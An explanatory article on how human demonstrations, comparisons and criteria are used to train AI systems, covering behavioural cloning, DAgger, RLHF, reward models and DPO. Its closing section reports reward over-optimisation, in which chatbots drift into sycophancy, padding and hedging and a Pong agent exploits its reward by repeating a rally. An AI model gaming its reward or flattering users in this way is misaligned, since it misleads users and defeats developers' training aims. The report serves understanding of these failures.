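# Human Feedback and Demonstrations in Training AI Systems, and Whether They Can Be Removed

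## What people supply when an AI system is trained

Training an AI system means adjusting it automatically, using examples and scores, until it behaves as its makers want. People supply much of what this requires. They write the text that language models learn to predict, steer robot arms through household chores so that a computer can record the movements, pick the better of two answers, and set the exam questions on which models practise. This work takes time and money, so researchers have been looking for ways to do without it, and several of their methods have "zero" in the name. Whether the name is accurate depends on what counts as human input, and deciding that requires some idea of how training works.

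### Policies, rewards and the stages of training

Training produces a *policy*, a rule for choosing what a system does next based on what it observes. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each possible action $a$ in a situation $s$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one possible policy is to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). For a robot arm, the situation is camera images and the current position of the joints, and the action is the next movement. For a self-driving car, the situation is camera, lidar and radar readings, and the actions are steering and braking.

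Training a system to answer questions begins with *pretraining*, in which the model processes an enormous quantity of existing text and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to predict each next token. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct prediction is the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but answers questions badly. When Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Asked for the capital of France, a base model might add questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering, because a list of similar questions is a reasonable guess at what a web page would contain next.

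*Post-training* is everything developers do after pretraining to make a model useful, capable and well behaved. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, completes the same opening with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Two techniques account for most of post-training.

One is *supervised learning*, which needs inputs paired with correct outputs. The model produces an output, and a program measures how far it is from the correct one and adjusts the parameters to reduce the gap. (Pretraining works the same way, but the text itself supplies the correct outputs.) In post-training, this step is called supervised fine-tuning, and the pairs are questions and good answers, which a person or another model must first write. If $y^*$ is the example answer to a question $x$, training minimises $-\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$, which means making the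 example answer as probable as possible.

*Reinforcement learning* has no need of an example to copy. The system tries something and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the attempt, and the learning algorithm makes actions that led to high scores more likely. The aim is the policy with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s, a) \,\right]$$

Lambert's thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random. After many rounds of trial and error, it heats the room when the room is cold, although nobody has shown it how.

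Someone has to choose a thermostat's target temperature, say 70°F, which is trivial. Choosing a target is the hard part for a system that answers questions, because no one has a formula for a helpful answer. OpenAI relied on human examples and comparisons to train InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe. According to Lambert, OpenAI first fine-tuned a base model on roughly 10,000 examples, most of them human-written. It then collected human comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts and used them to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, it ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score the answers.

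These quantities are tiny compared with those used in pretraining, and for some years post-training also used far less computing. According to Lambert, the reinforcement learning for R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, took 147,000 hours of processor time, while pretraining the model it was built on took 2.8 million. The amount of computing used in post-training has grown steeply since then.

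A robot arm can be trained in much the same stages. In *π\*0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a model already pretrained on images and language, and trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. To teach a particular chore, such as making espresso, they added demonstrations of it and then let the robot practise. The reward depended on whether each attempt was labelled a success or a failure, and an expert could take over the controls to correct a mistake. On some of the hardest tasks, the practice more than doubled the number of jobs the robot finished in a given time and roughly halved its failures.

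Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, trains its driving model in a similar way. Part of the model draws on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. According to *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), Waymo fine-tuned this part on its own driving data. The imitation stage is simple in concept. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides, Vanhoucke summarises it as "Let's remember what the expert did and copy them!" The slides then describe a further stage that uses rankings to bring the copied behaviour closer to human preferences. Next, the model practises in a simulator where, according to Waymo (2026), the surrounding traffic reacts when the car swerves or brakes, which makes reinforcement learning possible.

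### Five kinds of human input

People contribute to training at several points, and their input can be divided into five kinds: raw material, demonstrations, judgements, goals and criteria, and live supervision.

*Raw material* is text, images, sound and video that people mostly made for purposes other than training AI. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's training data came to more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of this was synthetic, made by models including OpenAI's earlier ones, and some came from people's use of products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist, and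 points out that no equivalent public stock of robot data is available. A company that wants recordings of robot arms folding shirts therefore has to make them.

A *demonstration* is a record of a person doing the task, for the system to copy. For a question-answering model, it is a well-written answer. OpenAI, for instance, worked with experienced professionals to create data representing the kind of office work it wanted GPT-6 Astra to help with. For a robot arm, the usual method has long been teleoperation. A person uses a set of controls to move the robot through the job while a computer records the robot's state and the view from its cameras. The model then learns to predict the next movement at each point in the recording. The great advantage of these recordings is that they match what the robot can physically do. However, making them requires a robot and a person for as long as the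 recording lasts, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of them are useful. The boundary between demonstrations and raw material is not sharp. A worked solution to an algebra problem on a web page is raw material during pretraining, but it also demonstrates algebra.

*Judgements* are people's assessments of what the system has produced, such as which of two answers is better or whether a robot folded a shirt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers, engaged through data work platforms, who select preferred responses, evaluate safety and test the models adversarially by trying to provoke bad behaviour. Judging is often easier than doing. For example, many people who could not write a good sonnet can tell which of two is worse. Judgements also capture preferences that nobody has managed to put into words, which Lambert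 considers the original reason for training on human feedback.

*Goals and criteria* define what counts as doing well. They include the tasks a system practises, the tests it must pass, the rules it should follow and the formula for its reward. Unlike a judgement, which concerns one output or one pair of outputs, a written criterion applies to any number of them. The thermostat's two-degree band is a criterion, and so is the answer key to a maths exam. Anthropic aims its post-training at the values set out in a written constitution. Waymo has an automated "Critic" that picks out undesirable driving, on the road and in simulation, for its engineers to review, which it can do only because someone first decided what counts as undesirable. This is the easiest of the five inputs to overlook because there is so little of it, although a few lines of code can govern millions of practice attempts.

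*Live supervision* means watching the system while it acts, in training or in service, and stepping in when something goes wrong, as the expert does when taking over the espresso-making robot. For language models, this work is partly monitoring, and machines have begun to do some of it. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model trained with other models in a significant supervising role. Live supervision can also produce the other kinds of input. When Amin and colleagues' experts corrected the robot mid-task, the corrections went into the training data and served as demonstrations in the next round. The five kinds are therefore best understood as things people do, and one recording may well contain two of them.

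### What a "zero" method removes

Whether human input can be removed is therefore five questions, and the answers may differ for a single system. The notation in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. Supervised fine-tuning of a reasoning model uses triples $(x, c^*, y^*)$ of a question, a worked solution and a final answer. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check uses only pairs $(x, y^*)$. The model writes its own working, and a program compares the result with the known answer. This removes the demonstration, $c^*$, but keeps the question and the known answer.

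DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, is a model of this type. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it no worked solutions in post-training and asked nobody to rate its reasoning. People still supplied raw material and criteria. The base model had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, the practice problems included 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, each with a reference answer, and the researchers wrote the rules for the reward. They also acknowledge that the pretraining text contained a substantial amount of worked reasoning, so the model did learn from some demonstrations.

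Zhao and colleagues also removed the questions and answers set by people. Their model invents its own programming puzzles, and a computer runs the code to check them. It still begins as a pretrained language model, and the researchers chose the three types of puzzle and the formula that rewards puzzles for being neither trivial nor impossible. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two models without any natural data. Both started from random parameters, and one learned to write small programs while the other learned to predict their output. This early proof of concept still relied on people's choices. The researchers chose their reward after trying several at small scale, and they tuned the training settings by checking the second model's predictions on natural text and DNA sequences.

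Compared with earlier methods, a "zero" method usually removes one or two of the five inputs. In all three projects, people still decided what would earn a reward.

Researchers want to remove human input partly for practical reasons. Experts are expensive, teleoperation occupies both a robot and its operator, and a program can grade an answer far faster than a person can read one. Another reason is that a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations, as Amin and colleagues note. Guo and colleagues similarly suspected that human examples would keep a model from finding better ways of reasoning than people use. In their "Era of Experience" thesis, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton go further, arguing that AI systems will come to learn mainly from their own experience.

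Human feedback is hard to remove because what the system should aim for depends on what people want. Guo and colleagues still used human annotation for tasks, such as writing, where they had no reliable automatic score. Lambert gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply bluntly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it, while a warmer one begins by acknowledging that the situation sounds stressful. No proof checker or test suite can rank the two, because the better reply is the one the person would have preferred.

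## Learning by copying demonstrations

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation, then has the policy act on its predictions.

Suppose a team wants a program that can steer a kart in a video game. A person drives some laps, and several times a second the computer saves a pair: the picture on the screen, $s$, and the steering action the person took, $a$. A neural network then processes each saved picture and assigns a probability to every possible action. Training adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, to raise the probability of the action the person actually took. Over $N$ recorded pairs, it minimises

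$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This quantity is the negative log-likelihood, or log loss. If the network gives the driver's action a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that pair is 0.11. At 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so the penalty is largest when the network confidently disagrees with the driver. Finally, the team unplugs the controller and lets the network steer. The network takes in a picture and outputs an action, and the game produces the next picture.

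The method needs no reward function, and any software for supervised learning can run it. But the loss measures only how closely the policy matches the driver's actions in situations the driver met, not crashes or lap times.

### How small mistakes compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that the inputs a system receives in use will resemble its training data. That is reasonable for a program that labels photographs, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next. But when a network steers a kart in a video game, each action affects the next image it receives. If the kart drifts towards the edge of the track, the screen shows a view that is rare in the recordings. The network has been trained on few similar examples, so its next action is likely to be worse. Skilled demonstrators make this problem harder, because if they never go near the edge, their recordings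 don't show how to get back from it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a task last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost a policy $\pi$ can expect. If the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the demonstrator $\pi^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator visits, then

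$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) derives the square from a simple but pessimistic calculation. The policy makes its first mistake on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it fails at every step from then on, it loses $T-t+1$ steps, including the one with the mistake. A longer task offers more chances to make the first mistake and more steps to lose after it.

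A policy that departs from its demonstrator on 1% of steps makes at least one mistake in nearly two-thirds of 100-step runs, because $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it wastes 37 steps per run, averaged over when that mistake could occur. The bound gives $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$, the whole run, because it covers the worst case. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. With mistakes on 0.1% of steps, a 100-step task loses about 5 steps and a 200-step task about 19. If the policy could recover from each mistake by the next step, the 1% error rate would waste one step in a hundred.

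### DAgger, or asking the expert again

The obvious remedy is to collect examples of the situations that the recordings lack. Nobody knows in advance which ones those are, so Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let the learner find them by making its own mistakes. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), runs as follows:

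1. The expert performs the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the computer records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The computer adds the new pairs to the old ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the team keeps the policy that does best in validation.

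Early policies reach situations that a better policy would never reach. The algorithm can therefore let the expert act for part of each round, and reduce that part as training goes on. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often worked best.

The guarantee depends on a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ *in the situations it visits itself* satisfies

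$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon T$$

and DAgger finds a policy that comes within a constant of this, provided the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. If a good driver can put a steering mistake right at a cost of three steps, then $u = 3$, and a 1% error rate costs about 3 steps in 100 instead of 37. If the mistake sends the kart over a cliff, no expert can retrieve it. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the quadratic penalty returns. No cleverer algorithm escapes this. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, quadratic growth is unavoidable even for a learner that can question the expert during training.

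DAgger demands a lot of the person who labels the data. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the expert has to decide at each visited state whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have been. Labelling someone else's driving is odd because the labeller never feels the vehicle respond to their corrections. With a real car, a half-trained policy would also have to be in control while the labeller watched. Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games, where a crash does no harm. A person supplied the steering for *Super Tux Kart*, but the expert for *Super Mario Bros.* was a near-optimal planning program that could label as many states as the algorithm needed. Physical Intelligence's espresso robot used a less demanding method, in which the expert took over only when something was going wrong.

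### When plain cloning is enough

The extra labelling is worthwhile only if plain cloning's error grows with the square of the task's length, and in some settings it need not. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) credits Foster and colleagues with showing in 2024 that using the log loss given above can remove the dependence on task length.

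The classical bound on loss over $T$ steps takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given, but longer demonstrations also contain more examples. If one policy serves for every step, $n$ demonstrations of length $T$ provide $nT$ training pairs, and the error rate can fall roughly as $1/(nT)$. If the whole run is worth at most 1, as when a task simply succeeds or fails, the expected loss is no more than the chance of making any mistake. That chance is about $\varepsilon T$, or $1/n$, which does not depend on length. If every step carries its own reward, the loss is about $\varepsilon T^2$, or $T/n$, which grows linearly with length, as DAgger's does.

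The benefit holds only if the total reward stays within a fixed range, the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, and the set of policies it might learn is not too large for the data. A policy with a separate rule for every time step loses the benefit, because each demonstration then provides just one example per rule.

A further condition is that actions be discrete, which excludes much of robotics. A policy that chooses among buttons or tokens can match the demonstrator exactly, but one that outputs a joint angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of algorithms, the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Even infinitely long demonstrations do not help. Exponential growth is far worse than quadratic growth. A deviation that grew by 10% at each step would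 be nearly 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* reports that two remedies from robotics practice help. With action chunking, the policy commits to a short sequence of movements at a time, so it has fewer chances to react to its own errors. Exploratory data collection disturbs the demonstrator's movements during recording so that the data includes recoveries. It has the same purpose as DAgger, but the expert does all the work in advance.

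### Supervised fine-tuning

The step that turns a base language model into one that answers questions is also behavioural cloning. The fine-tuning loss for an example answer $y^*$ to a question $x$ is a sum over the answer's tokens $y^*_1, y^*_2, \ldots$:

$$-\log \pi(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_{t-1})$$

Each term is one recorded pair, where the situation is the question plus the answer so far and the action is the next token. As Lambert notes, developers leave the question's tokens out of the sum, so that the model is trained to write answers but not to predict what users will ask. They also make smaller adjustments at each step than in pretraining, to preserve what the model learned there. For the open model OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI reduced the peak learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1 \times 10^{-5}$.

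Compounding error also occurs in language models, where it is called *exposure bias*. In training, the model learns to predict each token of an answer from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own, so one poor choice can lead to text unlike anything in the examples. Lambert warns against applying the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound literally here, because the bound counts each action as right or wrong, while a language model learns a distribution over possible next tokens, several of which are usually acceptable.

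People wrote the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing those who did well on a screening test. The fine-tuning set covered about 13,000 prompts. Customers of the earlier GPT-3 rarely phrased their requests as instructions, so the contractors at first wrote prompts as well as answers. Later prompts came mostly from people trying out early versions of InstructGPT. The contractors had to infer what each user wanted, consider truthfulness and possible harm, and skip requests that were too unclear.

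For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on the 13,000 demonstrations. The test favoured the demonstrations because its prompts came from the same source, but the public data also matched customers' requests poorly. It consisted largely of tasks a program can grade, such as classification, whereas more than half of the requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

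Another result shows that log loss tracks quality only loosely. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model's predictions of unseen answers began to get worse. Ouyang and colleagues still trained it for 16 passes, because people preferred the answers it gave after more training.

Models now write most such demonstrations. Tülu 3's fine-tuning set has about a million examples, mainly from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert concludes that model-written answers have "largely won" at this stage of training because they are better than what most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. People still write many of the prompts, which determine what the model learns about, and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can cause *model collapse*, in which its writing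 becomes narrower and its errors more frequent. Lambert thinks developers can largely avoid this by filtering the data, removing duplicates, using several different models as teachers and mixing in human text.

A model also makes a far more patient DAgger expert than a person. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model works out, at every token, how probable it would have made the student's choice. If the student $\pi_\theta$ chose token $a$ in situation $s$, the training signal is

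$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

which is positive when the teacher favours the token more than the student does. The student thus receives a correction at each point in its own answer, including the points where it has already gone wrong. No person could label thousands of tokens per answer in this way. DeepSeek used more than ten specialist teachers for its V4 model, and Lambert lists Qwen3 and GLM-5 among other models trained with some form of the method.

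### Can a copy surpass its teacher?

Whether the teacher is a person or a model, the log loss is lowest when the copy is exact. This is the basis of the claim that imitation can at best match its demonstrations. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give it a precise form. Suppose $k$ experts $f_1, \ldots, f_k$ contribute equally to the data. With unlimited data, the policy with the lowest loss is their average, $\bar f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$, which amounts to picking an expert at random each time and doing what they would do. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs:

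$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed the best of the numbers that go into it, so the copy cannot beat the best expert.

The proof holds only if the policy acts with exactly the probabilities it learned. If ten chess players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose at random among six bad ones, a faithful copy also plays the best move 40% of the time. A policy that always takes its most probable action plays the best move every time, because each bad move has only a 10% probability. Developers can make a trained policy favor its most probable actions by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random each choice is.

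Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models on plain-text game records from the chess site Lichess, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both played at around 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, presumably the ones where a weak player blunders and loses the game.

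A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the stronger players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. Voting removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it keeps a mistake when most players misunderstand a position in the same way. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

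Demonstrators can differ in their skills as well as their errors. If one player knows openings, another knows endgames and each moves at random elsewhere, the most common move in each phase will be the specialist's, so a model that copies it will beat both players over a whole game. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection and distinguishes it from the denoising in the chess experiment. Its third category is skill generalisation, in which a model combines what different experts know to do something none of them could do alone. In experiments with simulated experts who each knew part of a body of facts, several kinds of diversity in the data helped models surpass the experts.

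Developers can also improve the quality of the demonstrations before training on them. Late in the training of R1, DeepSeek had the model produce many answers, discarded the poor ones and fine-tuned on about 800,000 of the rest. A model can improve on its average performance by copying only its own better answers, but a person or a program has to judge which answers are better, because the log loss does not measure their quality.

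## Learning from human comparisons

People usually find it easiest to judge which of two outputs is better. They can do this even for tasks that nobody could demonstrate, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Comparisons also tend to be more consistent than scores. Two teachers may mean different things by 7 out of 10, and one teacher's standards may drift over an afternoon of marking, yet the two may still agree on which of two essays is better. Lambert points out that a model can learn even from a choice between two wrong answers, provided one is clearer, safer or less wrong.

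A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, much less than a written answer. Developers therefore need either a very large number of comparisons or a way to learn more from each one.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

A reinforcement learning agent can need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of the agent's practice and trained a reward model to predict how they would judge the rest.

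Three processes ran at the same time. The policy practised the task, with the reward model's predictions as its reward. A computer took pairs of one- to two-second clips from this practice and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. The reward model adjusted its predictions to fit all the choices so far. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds on average.

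To test this, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, and training on 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The policy never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game *Enduro*, human feedback beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own score. That algorithm seldom passed another car by chance, so it had little to learn from, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Giving the feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment.

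Some behaviours had no reward function. The researchers could not see how to write one for backflips, for example, but in under an hour they made 900 comparisons that taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do them, landing upright each time.

Comparisons also combine well with demonstrations. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used both to train agents on nine games, without the game scores. These agents beat those trained by imitation alone on seven games and played better than people on two, which a faithful copy of human play could not have done.

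### Fitting a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the recipe behind InstructGPT, applies the same approach to language models, with people comparing answers instead of clips.

To fit the reward model, developers need a formula that links rewards, which nobody can observe, to choices, which anyone can record. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If a prompt $x$ has two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

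$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the rewards are 2 and 1, this is $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about a 73% chance that the person prefers the first answer. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the gap matters. Chess ratings work in the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

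Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. When the person picks the answer with a reward of 2 over the one with a reward of 1, the loss is 0.31. When they pick the other, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two rewards towards the opposite order. The formula implies that people almost never get an obvious comparison wrong, which is too generous to a tired contractor. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

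For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts would have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, so they processed each prompt's pairs as a single unit. Reward models trained on some contractors' rankings predicted other contractors' choices about 70% of the time, close to the 73% rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

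### Reward minus a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to score well with the reward model. Without a restraint, the policy may drift into strange text unlike anything the contractors compared, where the reward model's predictions mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

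$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one more often produces answers that the old one would rarely have given. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

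Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 2 and 1, the reference policy gives each answer half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. Keeping the reference policy gives an average reward of 1.5 with no penalty. Always giving the better answer gives a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of $\log 2$, about 0.69, which leaves 1.31. The best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. Its average reward is 1.73 and its penalty is 0.11, which leaves 1.62. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the best policy would give the better answer more than 99.99% of the time.

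Real prompts have too many possible answers to list, so the policy learns by trial and error, writing answers and receiving scores for them. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update.

### What the comparisons did for InstructGPT

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

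Some of this gain came from the demonstrations used in the first stage of training. Against a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the demonstrations alone, InstructGPT won 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising (21% against 41%).

Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not merely learned its own trainers' tastes. But none of the contractors had written the customers' prompts, so they could only guess what each customer wanted. The training also made the model worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, though Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

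### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF is cumbersome, because developers must train an additional model and keep generating new answers for it to score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective with supervised learning alone. Their method, DPO, begins with the known solution to the KL-penalised problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

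The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. (This is where the 73% in the two-answer example came from.) Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward function, in which the answers it has made more likely than the reference did are the ones with high rewards. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss, and grouping each policy's two probabilities together, gives a loss for the policy itself:

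$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 means the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. For answers 200 tokens long, that is an average gain of only about 5% per token. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the updates are largest for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

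DPO does not use a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning algorithm, but it needs the same record of which answers people preferred. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. For several months after DPO was published, nobody used it to train an influential model. According to Lambert, that changed in late 2023 with models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, whose developers had found that DPO needed a lower learning rate.

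Basic DPO learns from a fixed collection of answers. This can limit it, because comparisons are most useful when they cover the kinds of answer the model currently gives. Lambert notes that public collections, which pool answers from many different models, are a weaker substitute for such comparisons.

### Ratings, thumbs and written critiques

In many interfaces, raters mark how much better the preferred answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, although developers usually reduce this to a plain preference before training. Developers can also turn ratings of single answers into comparisons by pairing a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one. A thumbs up or down provides no pair for the Bradley-Terry formula, but developers can train on it directly with an algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. When a user corrects an answer, the original and the edited version form a pair. Image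 generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and their developers train on which one the user selects.

A written critique contains more information than any of these, since it can explain what is wrong. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model receives its own first answer and a person's comments on it, writes several revisions, and learns from the one that best reflects the comments. The model must already be capable enough to use the comments. In a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, while the two smallest versions succeeded about 1% of the time.

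### Over-optimisation

A reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit its errors. As training goes on, true quality typically rises, levels off and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps climbing. In chatbots, the results include padding, hedging, stock openings such as "Certainly!" and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Christiano and colleagues saw an early case when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. Their *Pong* policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same rally endlessly.

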